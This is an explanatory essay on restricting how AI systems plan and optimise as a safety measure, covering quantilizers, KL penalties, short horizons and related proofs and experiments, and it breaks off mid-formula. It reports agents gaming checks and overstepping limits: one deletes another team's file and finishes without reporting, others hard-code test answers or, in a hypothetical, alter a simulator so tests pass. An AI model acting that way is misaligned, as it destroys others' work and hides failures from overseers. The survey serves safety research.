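# Restricting how AI systems plan, form concepts and affect the world as a safety measure

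## What a planning system is made of and where it can be restricted

Much AI safety research tries to give systems the right goals. A smaller part assumes the goals will be somewhat wrong and restricts how systems pursue them. Designers can limit how hard a system searches for a high-scoring plan, how many future steps it takes into account, which plans it can produce, which concepts it plans with, and how much of the world its actions can change. A limit built into how a system plans, represents the world or acts is an *architectural restriction*. An instruction is weaker because the system receives it as text and may not follow it.

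Limits could be placed on different parts of a planning system. Its *world model* predicts what will follow from an action. Its *planner* generates sequences of actions and compares them using an *objective*, which scores each predicted outcome. Its *actions* are the ways it can affect anything outside itself, such as commands on a computer, movements of a robot arm or messages to people. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, lists several ways to build a planner: symbolic planners, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), model predictive control, behaviour trees, large language models and hybrids of these.

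### One task, followed through

Suppose a software company keeps a build cache, a shared store of compiled files that saves each team from compiling them again. The disk is filling up, and someone asks an agent to free some space. The agent reads the list of files and their sizes. Its world model predicts how much space each deletion would free. Its planner generates candidate plans: delete forty small files that nobody has opened for months, write to the teams and wait for answers, or delete the largest file. The objective scores each plan by megabytes freed. Deleting the largest file scores highest, so the agent issues that command.

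An agent did roughly this in a test from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on safety tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The search described above is an idealisation. Agents like this one run on language models, and no programmer wrote a separate planner or world model into them.

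Still, the idealised version shows where restrictions could be applied. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a system favours higher-scoring plans over ordinary ones; with less of it, the planner would accept any plan that freed enough room. A rule on plan generation could keep the planner from proposing to delete a file that somebody opened this week. The objective could penalise *side effects*, meaning changes in the world that the task did not call for. The file system could block the agent from deleting other teams' files. Some restrictions would make things worse, though. With a shorter *planning horizon* (the number of future steps that count when the system chooses an action), the system would not take into account the broken build that turns up tomorrow, and a world model limited to file names and sizes could not represent that another team needs the file.

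### Proxy objectives and reward hacking

The agent did well as measured by megabytes freed. That measure is a *proxy objective*, a measurable goal that a system optimises in place of what its designers want. Here the designers wanted to free disk space without anybody losing work. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy in a way the designers would reject.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) writes $r^*(x,y)$ for the true objective, which nobody observes directly, and $\tilde{r}(x,y)$ for the proxy, where $y$ is an output in a situation $x$. The proxy is misspecified whenever it fails to rank outputs in the same order as $r^*$, and the survey calls the difference $\Delta = r^* - \tilde{r}$ the *proxy gap*. A gap is harmless if the proxy overstates the worth of every plan by the same amount, because the ranking of plans stays the same. But suppose the forty stale files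 in the cache total 7,000 MB. The proxy then ranks the large file first, 9,100 to 7,000, while the true objective ranks it last. Reward hacking begins when optimisation shifts a system towards outputs like this, with high $\tilde{r}$ and low $r^*$.

The survey links this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Early in training, a high proxy score tends to go with real quality. Further optimisation takes the system into unfamiliar situations, where a high score no longer goes with quality. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats some standard cases: an agent in a racing game that circles to collect points and never finishes the race, and language models that hard-code answers to pass a program's tests.

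None of this requires malice. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), summing up the literature, concludes that the gap between a proxy and the real goal widens with optimisation pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends. It also cites a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising an evaluation signal with finitely many dimensions must put too little effort into the dimensions of quality that the signal omits. Here the signal omitted the other team's work, and a more competent planner would have found the 9,100 MB file faster.

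How often agents behave like this depends heavily on the model and the setting. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with six frontier models and told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, 33% of the agents cheated. Faisal reports that on Gray Swan's benchmark, the share of cheating runs, averaged over 25 scenarios, ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The benchmark counts as cheating not only tampering with a scorer but also reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

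User complaints have a different emphasis. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified incidents from public posts, sorted by a language model. Incidents can have more than one label: 43.4% involve overeagerness, 17.2% involve destructive action, and 6.0% involve reward hacking, which the site defines more narrowly. People who post complaints don't represent all users, and users can't report cheating they don't notice. Even so, much of the everyday trouble seems to come from agents doing more than anyone asked.

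### Mending the goal or bounding the optimisation

One response to an imperfect objective is to keep adding terms for whatever it left out, such as other teams' work, until it matches its purpose. Another is to accept that the two will never match exactly and to limit what a planner can do as a result of the mismatch. A research proposal called *optimisation-bounding* takes the second approach. It would limit which plans a system generates, how the system forms *abstractions* (simplified descriptions of the world that drop some details so that planning is feasible), and how far the causal effects of its actions spread. The hope is that a system with imperfect goals could then do demanding engineering work without having any route to catastrophe.

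The proposal's example is a chess program that searches a tree of possible moves. An engineer who understands the search can make a small change to it that stops the program from ever considering a move that sacrifices the queen, even if they don't know why the program rates one position above another. Nobody has to inspect each plan, because the search never produces the forbidden ones.

A chess program barred from sacrificing its queen will miss some wins. The restriction also works only because chess has exact rules. Even then, the program has to look at the opponent's reply to tell a sacrifice from an exchange, and the engineer has to decide how many replies to check. No one has a definition that a search procedure could use to rule out plans that would quietly disrupt another team's work or cause far worse harm.

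The same proposal distinguishes limits on a system's footprint from limits on its reasoning. A footprint limit treats the system as a black box. It compares the world after the system acts with how the world would have been if it had done nothing, and keeps the difference small in space, time and causal reach. A limit on reasoning works inside the system, for instance by capping the complexity of a plan or the number of concepts that go into it. The proposal favours limits on reasoning, on the grounds that a footprint is hard to specify without knowing how the system represents the world. That worry is reasonable, but limiting reasoning requires a planner that engineers can locate and alter, while a footprint limit can at least be tried on a system that nobody understands.

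Optimisation-bounding is still a research direction. If someone finds constraints that rule out the dangerous kinds of optimisation, and engineers can build them in, the result would be a bounded system. The proposal lists candidates such as short plans, few abstract concepts and a small causal footprint, but describes the set needed for safety as unknown. It has no worked-out constraint set or experimental support, and it relies on the unproven assumption that all general intelligences share a structure on which the constraints could act.

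Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, makes another proposal of this kind and intervenes a step earlier. Chang would leave the planner alone and put a layer above it that reworks the objective before any optimisation begins:

$$U' = T(U; H, R, I)$$

Here $U$ is the original objective, $H$ the period over which consequences count, $R$ the range of people for whom they count, and $I$ the boundary past which a loss cannot be undone. The layer may not silently set any of these to zero. A second component checks whether an action is admissible under legitimate governance. A third settles conflicts by revising the objective, choosing a reversible holding action, escalating or refusing. A fourth lets people amend the rules. In Chang's motivating case, which closely resembles the build cache example, an agent told to clean up a code repository deletes the tests, removes inconvenient files and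 reports success.

Chang rejects the obvious objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would consider long-term effects and other people without an extra layer, arguing that more optimisation of a fixed objective never supplies the authority to question that objective. This seems right as far as it goes, but the difficulty remains inside $T$, because the layer can protect the other team's file only if it already contains the information that the team exists and needs the file. Chang leaves the formulas for the quantities the layer would compute, and any empirical validation, to later work.

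### Cannot, no reason to, told not to

Restrictions also differ in what keeps a system from taking an action. The system may be unable to take it, its training may have given it no reason to, or it may only have instructions not to.

Inability is the strongest of these. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) describes software that filters a company's functions by permission before the model receives them, so the model is never offered an unauthorised action. Code enforces this regardless of what the model outputs. *Parallax* (2026) goes further and argues that no safeguard that works at the level of language can make agents safe. It says that prompts, output filters and training on human feedback improve a model's judgements but don't constrain its actions. It draws a comparison with an operating system, which keeps a compromised program away from the core of the machine without relying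 on the program to behave well.

The comparison works well for actions that an agent never needs. It helps less with the build cache, because an agent that cannot delete files cannot do the job. Permissions could separate one team's files from another's if somebody had recorded which files each team was using. Limiting what an agent is able to do is therefore only as effective as the line people draw between permitted and forbidden actions, and drawing that line brings back part of the problem of specifying the objective.

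A *causal influence diagram* can help show whether training gives a system a reason to influence something. It is a graph of arrows without loops, whose nodes stand for an agent's decision, its utility (the score it maximises) and the other variables in its environment. An arrow means that one thing causally affects another, and an arrow into the decision marks what the agent can observe. The agent has a *control incentive* over a variable if it could score higher by influencing that variable. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. Their example is a recommender that selects posts to maximise clicks. Posts change the user's opinions, and opinions change what the user clicks on, so the system can gain by making users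 more emotional and hence more predictable. Their redesigned system instead maximises the number of clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, so it can't raise its score by changing the user's opinions, although its posts may still change them.

The method requires the designers to know the causal relations, and it cannot measure how strong an incentive is. *Discovering Agents* (2022) returns to content recommendation and finds that, on one plausible reading, a recommender adapts its posts to how they influence people, which amounts to steering those people. The paper concludes that this kind of analysis is reliable only when no arrows run into the rules that govern the non-decision variables.

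The build cache example shows a simpler problem. The agent had no incentive to break the other team's build, because no path runs from that team's work to megabytes freed, but it still deleted the file. The definition of a control incentive deliberately excludes side effects, and removing a system's reasons to manipulate people does not prevent damage that it has no reason to avoid.

A system can also be set up so that it never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world through its answers. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, consider a question-answering system that earns reward for correct forecasts. If people trust the system, its forecast that a company will go bankrupt may scare off investors and cause the bankruptcy. Armstrong's remedy, the *counterfactual oracle*, flips a biased coin for each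 question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is zero whether or not it is right. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system later receives 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. The system gains no reward from influencing people because it is rewarded only for answers they don't read. The drawback is that people can't use the answers given on tails.

Instructions are the weakest restriction and by far the easiest to apply. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 security puzzles under three sets of instructions. The models attempted to cheat on 33.0% of tasks when the instructions didn't mention cheating, 18.6% when they were plainly asked to solve the puzzle legitimately, and 8.5% when they were given a severe warning. The prohibition did not reduce useful work, as honest solutions rose from 132 without a warning to 174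 under the severe one. But eight models still passed at least one puzzle by cheating under the severe warning, and Gemini 3 Flash cheated more than twice as often with the plain request as without it (69.6% against 30.4%, on only 23 tasks). The severe warning also threatened automatic failure, which may account for some of the drop.

It also listed the forbidden acts one by one, which leaves open whether instructions prevent cheats that nobody thought to list. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested this by planting detectable hacks in coding tasks. Kouremetis and colleagues recommend warnings as a first layer that takes almost no effort to add, alongside controls such as cutting off internet access and isolating the agent's machine.

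## Limiting how hard a system optimises

Warnings and permission rules don't weaken a system's search for high-scoring plans. Designers could instead limit how hard the system optimises, so that one with a flawed proxy objective never reaches the plans where the flaw does serious damage. This reduces performance, and it would be a poor choice if designers could fix the objective with more work. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that designers could not fix it for a very capable system, and prove this under conditions that should be examined closely.

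### How much a safe objective would have to specify

In their model, an agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward $\hat r$, while the designer cares about a true reward $r^*$. Both rewards are *consequentialist*, meaning they depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about. An outcome is a whole future course of events.

The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first is an uninformed policy, one with no information about the environment or what the designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a randomly initialised neural network falls over and stays down. The best expected true reward that any such policy can get is the *contemporary value* $V_0$. The second baseline is a highly capable agent that maximises an uninformed reward function. For example, a superintelligent robot might rearrange the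 world to suit an arbitrary score. The best expected true reward obtainable this way is the *primordial value* $\bar V$, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the resulting true reward. Marklund and colleagues have in mind settings where $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are close to zero and $V_0$ is well above them. They place a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ between $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ and $V_0$, and call any performance below it catastrophic. An incompetent system stays above the threshold because doing that much harm takes skill.

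Theorem 1 concerns an agent that optimises its proxy fully and still performs at or above $V^\dagger$. The proxy must then carry at least this much information about the true reward:

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sup_{o} p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\right)$$

The left side is a number of bits. A fixed-length message must contain at least that many bits if the agent is to construct such a proxy from it, whether the message is a formula or a set of human ratings.

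The second factor on the right is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For two biased coins with chances $a$ and $b$ of landing heads, it equals $a\log(a/b)+(1-a)\log((1-a)/(1-b))$. It grows as the primordial term approaches zero, which roughly means that safe outcomes become rarer and take more bits to single out. The first factor comes from *attainability*, $p_{\text{att}}(o)$, which is the chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent trying to produce outcome $o$ would succeed. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the environment will permit, so if each safe outcome has a chance $p$ of being attainable, the agent needs a list of about $1/p$ of them before it can expect to reach one.

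Take a threshold of 0.5, a primordial term of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million. The KL factor is

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx 2.82-0.49=2.33 \text{ bits},$$

and multiplying by a million gives about 2.3 million bits.

That is roughly 290 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photograph. Marklund and colleagues consider a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the terabytes describe an outcome in full, whereas the KL factor counts only the bits needed to pick out a safe one. Safe outcomes would have to be extremely rare for that factor to reach terabytes. The bound is much more worrying if attainability is far below one in a million, as it may well be for an exact course of future events.

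The theorem also assumes that what the designer wants is independent of what is attainable, and that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. Under the second assumption, learning that one outcome is good gives no information about another that differs by a single line in a log file, which is clearly not how human preferences work. Theorem 2 relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into cells, with reward constant within a cell and independent between cells. The agent can therefore generalise perfectly within a cell but not at all between cells. The bound keeps its form but uses the attainability of cells instead of single outcomes.

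Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. This is open to doubt, because the bound depends on the *most* attainable cell, and a broad cell might contain some outcome that a capable agent can nearly always reach. The first factor would then be close to 1, and the example would need about 2.3 bits. The theorem doesn't establish whether human preferences are coarse enough for such cells to exist, which is an empirical question, and Marklund and colleagues leave richer forms of generalisation to later work.

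The grid example illustrates the underlying worry without any of these assumptions. Suppose the agent's proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An engineer who foresaw this could patch the reward, but nobody can list every such failure beforehand.

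### Goldilocks' Law

If the objective can't carry enough information, the remaining option in this model is to optimise it less. Marklund and colleagues start from $P_0$, the uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies, and choose a distribution over policies that solves

$$\hat P_\lambda \in \arg\max_P \left(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim P}[\text{proxy value of }\pi]-d_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)\right).$$

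The KL term penalises distance from the starting distribution $P_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the optimisation pressure. The solution multiplies each policy's starting probability by $e^{\lambda \times \text{proxy value}}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two policies start out equally likely and differ by 0.1 in proxy value, the better one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\lambda=10$ and about 22,000 times as likely at $\lambda=100$.

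Theorem 3, called Goldilocks' Law, states that however few bits $K$ the designer can communicate, there is some optimisation pressure $\lambda>0$ and some proxy with at most $K$ bits of information about $r^*$ for which the expected true value exceeds $V_0$. The theorem assumes only that the sets of policies and outcomes are finite and that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

The theorem proves that a useful level of restriction exists but does not show how to find it. It also allows the proxy to vary with $\lambda$, so it guarantees nothing about the proxy a company already has. It does not quantify the improvement either. Beating $V_0$ may mean little if $V_0$ is the performance of a robot lying on the floor, although in the grid example $V_0$ is the performance of the grid as people run it today.

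Some experiments can show how much optimisation is best. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) summarises work in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised a proxy and plotted a "real" reward against the KL distance from the base policy. The curve was roughly an upside-down parabola. They could see its peak because they had written the real reward function themselves, which designers of a deployed system cannot do.

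Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate in advance the breaking point where optimising a proxy further makes the true result worse. They draw on mathematical results showing that if extreme values of the gap between proxy and goal are more common than extreme values of the goal, the highest proxy scores come mostly from a large gap, and further optimisation can eventually do harm. These results cover particular families of distributions, and knowing which case applies would require measuring the goal itself. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin. However, such a margin is hard to size if nobody can locate the breaking point.

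### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* sets the optimisation pressure by reference to ordinary behaviour instead of the unknown breaking point. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it needs a *base policy*, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. The system ranks these actions by expected proxy score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that make up a fraction $q$ of the total probability, and picks from them at random. With $q=1$ it imitates the base policy, and as $q$ shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximiser restricted to actions the base policy might take.

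The safety guarantee takes two lines. Write $D(a)$ for the probability of action $a$ under the base policy and $Q_q(a)$ for its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding everything below the cut-off and rescaling the rest multiplies no probability by more than $1/q$, so for any harm $c(a)\ge 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c]=\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

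The expected harm from a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ is at most 100 times that of the base policy. Nobody has to define the harm or recognise the harmful actions for this cap to hold. Taylor proved that no strategy with the same cap gets a higher expected score.

In the build cache example, suppose that one engineer in 1,000 would delete the other team's large file. Since that action scores highest, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ takes it once in 100 attempts, and one with $q=0.01$ takes it once in ten. A maximiser takes it every time. The restriction therefore reduces the danger, but no company would want to give even the agent with $q=0.01$ access to its files.

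The guarantee depends on how safe the base policy is. If 2% of the base actions are ruinous, the bound for $q=0.01$ allows a harm rate of 200%, so it rules nothing out, and the whole top 1% could consist of ruinous actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes $q$ as a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, while the risk rises and the system may then suddenly fail. With numbers like these, performance could improve smoothly until the retained fraction was small enough for ruinous actions to dominate it.

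A quantilizer's risk also accumulates over repeated decisions. Suppose the base policy has a one in 100,000 chance of wrecking something at each decision, or about a 1% chance over 1,000 independent decisions. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ could raise the risk to one in 1,000 per decision, or about 63% over the same 1,000 decisions. Some harms also require several unusual actions in a row. If a base policy takes each of three such actions with probability one in 1,000, the full sequence has a one in a billion chance. Quantilizing each step separately can raise each probability a hundredfold, making the sequence a million times likelier. A designer can avoid this by treating an entire plan as one action, but must then find a base policy that produces good plans reasonably often.

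*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when a quantilizer's guarantee is useful. It divides the designer's true reward into the explicit score and an implicit part that the designer failed to write down, and assumes that the human demonstrations do reasonably well on the implicit part. If the implicit part can only subtract from the score, or can add at most a fixed amount, a quantilizer gives the best worst-case guarantee. If it can add or subtract without limit, only plain imitation has any guarantee. The method therefore suits proxies that overstate how good an action is, which is the usual complaint about proxies, better than those that miss large benefits.

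Carey also tested it in three small environments with deliberately poor proxies. In one, a simulated one-legged robot scored points for leaning forward, and the agent trained by reinforcement learning leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the reward-maximising agents on true performance in all three. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with $q=0.01$ did substantially better in the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two environments. Surprisingly, one of those two was a pinball game, the only environment where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

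Sources also disagree about whether limits on optimisation would carry over to successor agents. A *satisficer*, which accepts any action above a fixed score, might build a maximiser because that is an effective way to reach the score. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would avoid this if delegating to a maximiser would be bizarre under its base policy. *Embedded Agency* argues that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own restriction when it improves itself or builds new agents. They can both be right, because the protection comes entirely from the base policy. A base policy copied from AI engineers would offer little protection, since building and modifying agents is their job.

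### Staying close to a learned imitator

Developers who train large language models by reinforcement learning commonly apply a restriction of this kind, penalising the model's KL divergence from a base model that only predicts text. A quantilizer caps the ratio of each action's probability to its probability under the base policy, while a KL limit caps the average logarithm of that ratio. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ has a KL divergence of about 4.6 nats (units based on natural logarithms) from its base policy.

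The KL penalty rules out any action that is impossible under the base policy, because a policy that might take such an action would have infinite KL divergence from the base. But Cohen and colleagues point out that designers don't have the trusted human policy $\tau$ itself, only an imitator $\beta$ that learned from it. Good imitation makes $d_{\text{KL}}(\tau\|\beta)$ small, and the penalty makes $d_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\beta)$ small for the trained policy $\pi$, but $\pi$ can still be far from $\tau$. Suppose the human never presses a certain button, and the imitator, unable to rule it out, presses it once in 1,000 times. A trained policy that matches the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the human.

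Their main theorem shows that a capable optimiser can exploit this in new situations. It concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the human and gives more weight to shorter programs. For any hypothesis about how the human behaves and any event $E$ that has never happened, there is a twin hypothesis in which the human behaves identically until $E$ occurs and maximises the proxy from then on. The twin's program is only $\Delta$ bits longer, where $\Delta$ covers the code needed to describe $E$, the proxy and a search procedure, plus a term that depends on the target score and the history so far. The twin's weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the original, and past data can't distinguish the two because $E$ has never happened. The imitator therefore assigns some probability to near-perfect proxy maximisation after $E$. An agent with a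 KL allowance of about $\Delta$ can wait for a simple unprecedented event and then switch to that behaviour, even if the humans would never do so.

More training data barely helps. It rules out events that have now occurred, but the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Other distance measures can be worse. With a limit on total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability, only actions that maximise the proxy become more likely, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the human.

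Cohen and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in a real language model. Their agent played a teacher in a conversation, a copy of the Mixtral base model played the student, and the agent earned reward when a classifier rated the student's replies as positive. The KL allowance was 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. It used much of its allowance early to switch to silence, and staying silent then used almost none. The student's empty replies earned a neutral score of 0.5 each. The agents with 10 nats did the same with moderate success. An allowance of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence.

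GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, chose the untrained base model over the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of comparisons and over the 20-nat agent in 88.7%. The effect did not weaken in longer conversations, so developers should track the total divergence over an episode as well as the average per word.

The teacher's rudeness was far less serious than a catastrophe, and the experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the agent had learned too little. The experiment also does not test the assumption that near-optimal policies have short descriptions, because silence is simple for other reasons. It does show that a fairly tight KL limit can permit behaviour that the people who produced the data would hardly ever engage in.

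Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It assigns each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it, and asks a human for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, an agent that stays within a given KL distance of this imitator also stays within that distance of the real human. Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator, and it will sometimes ask for help instead of acting. Cohen and colleagues also accept that any such limit may hold back superhuman performance.

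### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, try to keep the benefit of asking for help without tying the agent to an imitator. Their agent maximises expected reward most of the time, but its prior restricts what it will try. True rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the prior allows rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and believes it could lose a great deal.

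A *mentor*, which is a human operator or AI policy that the designers trust, takes over whenever the predicted value of the agent's best policy drops to $-1$ or below. With $L=99$, a 2% probability that some novel situation means $-99$ forever is enough to trigger this, because $0.98\times 1-0.02\times 99=-1$. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn good strategies from them without exploring on its own.

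The safety theorem covers any kind of event $E$ that a computer program can recognise. If

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest such program and $C$ is a constant, the optimising part of the agent will never be the first to bring about $E$. A mentor has to do it first. The proof uses the same open-mindedness that made the Bayesian imitator exploitable. When $E$ has never happened, the prior can't exclude that it triggers the worst reward from then on, and the simpler $E$ is, the more weight that possibility gets. Nobody has to write $E$ down, which is a real advantage over rules that forbid listed actions. One setting of $L$ covers every sufficiently simple event at once.

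The deletion of a file that somebody opened today is a simple event, because a short program can recognise it. Recognising the disruption of another team's work takes a much longer program, and each extra bit doubles the required $L$. An event with a 100-bit description needs an $L$ above $10^{30}$. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of safety handovers stays finite over the agent's lifetime, but their upper bound on that number grows in proportion to $L$, so it is too large to be useful when $L$ is that size.

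They prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all times. The share of steps it hands to mentors for exploration falls to zero, but slowly. Under the schedule in their theorem, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, which looks roughly 100 steps ahead, would still hand mentors about 70% of its steps after a million steps. A different schedule might require less mentor time.

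The proofs assume that the agent's prior includes the true environment and that the mentors are safe, even when they take over in situations that another policy created. The agent is uncomputable, and no experiments yet show how it would trade safety against performance. The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad, so it would avoid a success that is simple to describe and that no mentor had ever achieved. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent, like a quantilizer, might create a successor without its restrictions, and that a mentor who then took over might be unable to stop the successor.

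### The cost of a uniform limit

In Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say that limiting optimisation while a trained system is at work could prevent reward hacking even if overseers failed to notice bad behaviour during training. But they don't expect the safety benefit of satisficers or quantilizers to justify the lost performance, because both methods restrict all of an agent's planning and execution uniformly. They would limit the agent's search for a faster sorting algorithm, where a strong search is harmless, as much as its search for ways to influence people.

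Shah and colleagues give no measurements for this judgement about lost performance. They note that most methods of limited optimisation remain untested in frontier systems, the notable exception being short-horizon training with feedback from a trusted overseer. Carey's results give their judgement some support, since quantilizers often failed to beat plain imitation. Taylor had anticipated part of the objection with a variant that would have low impact only in a chosen domain and could optimise harder elsewhere. This would sacrifice less performance, but someone would have to specify which domain needs protection.

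## Limiting how far ahead a system plans

Short-horizon training, the exception that Shah and colleagues noted, lets a system search hard for its best next step but doesn't reward it for what that step makes possible later. This could prevent a lot of harm, because many harmful plans need preparation. To inflate its own score, for example, an agent often has to interfere with the measuring equipment first, and the interference raises the score only later.

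Designers can shorten the planning horizon in the planner or in training. A short horizon in the planner limits how many future steps the system simulates before it acts. *Myopic training* reinforces each action based only on its immediate or near-term reward, but doesn't limit what the system can predict. Language models, for example, get their basic training by predicting one small piece of text at a time, yet they produce coherent paragraphs.

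### A planning world that stops after N steps

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, builds the short horizon into the planner. The agent records its observations, and a learning system turns the record into a function that predicts the next state of the world. At every step, the agent uses this function to build a *planning world*, a projection of the future from the current state. It finds the policy that earns the most reward in the planning world and takes that policy's first action in the real world.

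Holtman deliberately makes the planning world inaccurate, whereas designers normally want it to be as accurate as possible. The short-time-horizon agent's planning world stops after $N$ steps, although the agent itself keeps acting indefinitely. Suppose $N=10$, and building a tool reduces reward by one unit now and increases it by five units at step 15. The planning world includes the loss but not the gain, so the agent doesn't build the tool.

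Holtman lists three safety benefits. The agent never works on new capabilities that would take more than $N$ steps to benefit it, which makes it easier for overseers to foresee where its actions could lead. Mistakes in how the reward function values the far future have no immediate effect. The agent also has a weakness that people could exploit if they ever had to fight it.

Holtman gives no list of limits for this agent, but some follow from the construction. The horizon doesn't prevent harm that is rewarded quickly, such as deleting another team's file, which frees disk space immediately. The horizon also moves forward as the agent acts. If the agent completes the first six steps of the tool for some other reason, the return is only nine steps away, which gives the agent a reason to finish the tool. $N$ also counts steps, which may be a poor measure of danger for an agent that can do a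 great deal in ten commands. Holtman adds that almost any system that learns while it acts can make wrong predictions and do damage through random exploration.

### The harm a short horizon can cause

A planner that ignores the far future also ignores delayed harm. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes a moderator on a social network of five users: two extremists, two moderates and a connector, the only link between the two camps. The moderator decides once, at the start, whom to sanction. A sanction immediately cuts a user's polarisation to 0.2, from 1 for an extremist or 0.6 for the connector, and reduces their influence on others. It also creates resentment, which fades by only 5% per step and keeps pushing the user's polarisation up.

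The moderator's score penalises polarisation and disagreement between connected users, so values closer to zero are better:

| Steps counted | Sanction nobody | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A planner that looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector too, because this quickly stops polarisation from reaching the moderates. But the connector has ties to all four other users, and the resentment slowly spreads through those ties. About 90% of it remains after two steps. A planner that looks ten steps ahead leaves the connector alone, which is the best choice in the long run. Sanctioning the connector is worse by about 0.32.

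This planner has the correct objective, an exact model of the network and perfect optimisation, so the whole loss comes from its short horizon. However, Kanwal and colleagues built the example to produce a reversal, so it doesn't show how common reversals are. Even the short-sighted choice is much better than sanctioning nobody.

Holtman's second benefit has the same cause as this loss. A system that gives the far future no weight avoids the reward function's errors about it, but also loses whatever the function gets right. A designer who wants the system to optimise over a short horizon and still act with foresight has to get that foresight from another source.

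### Myopic training with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, get it from an overseer. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method from Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent in state $s_i$ to pick the action $a_i$ with the highest value of

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right],$$

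where $r$ is the reward, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. The sum passes credit back from later rewards to the actions that made them possible. Purely myopic training drops the sum and keeps only $r(s_i,a_i)$. MONA drops it too, but adds a second reward:

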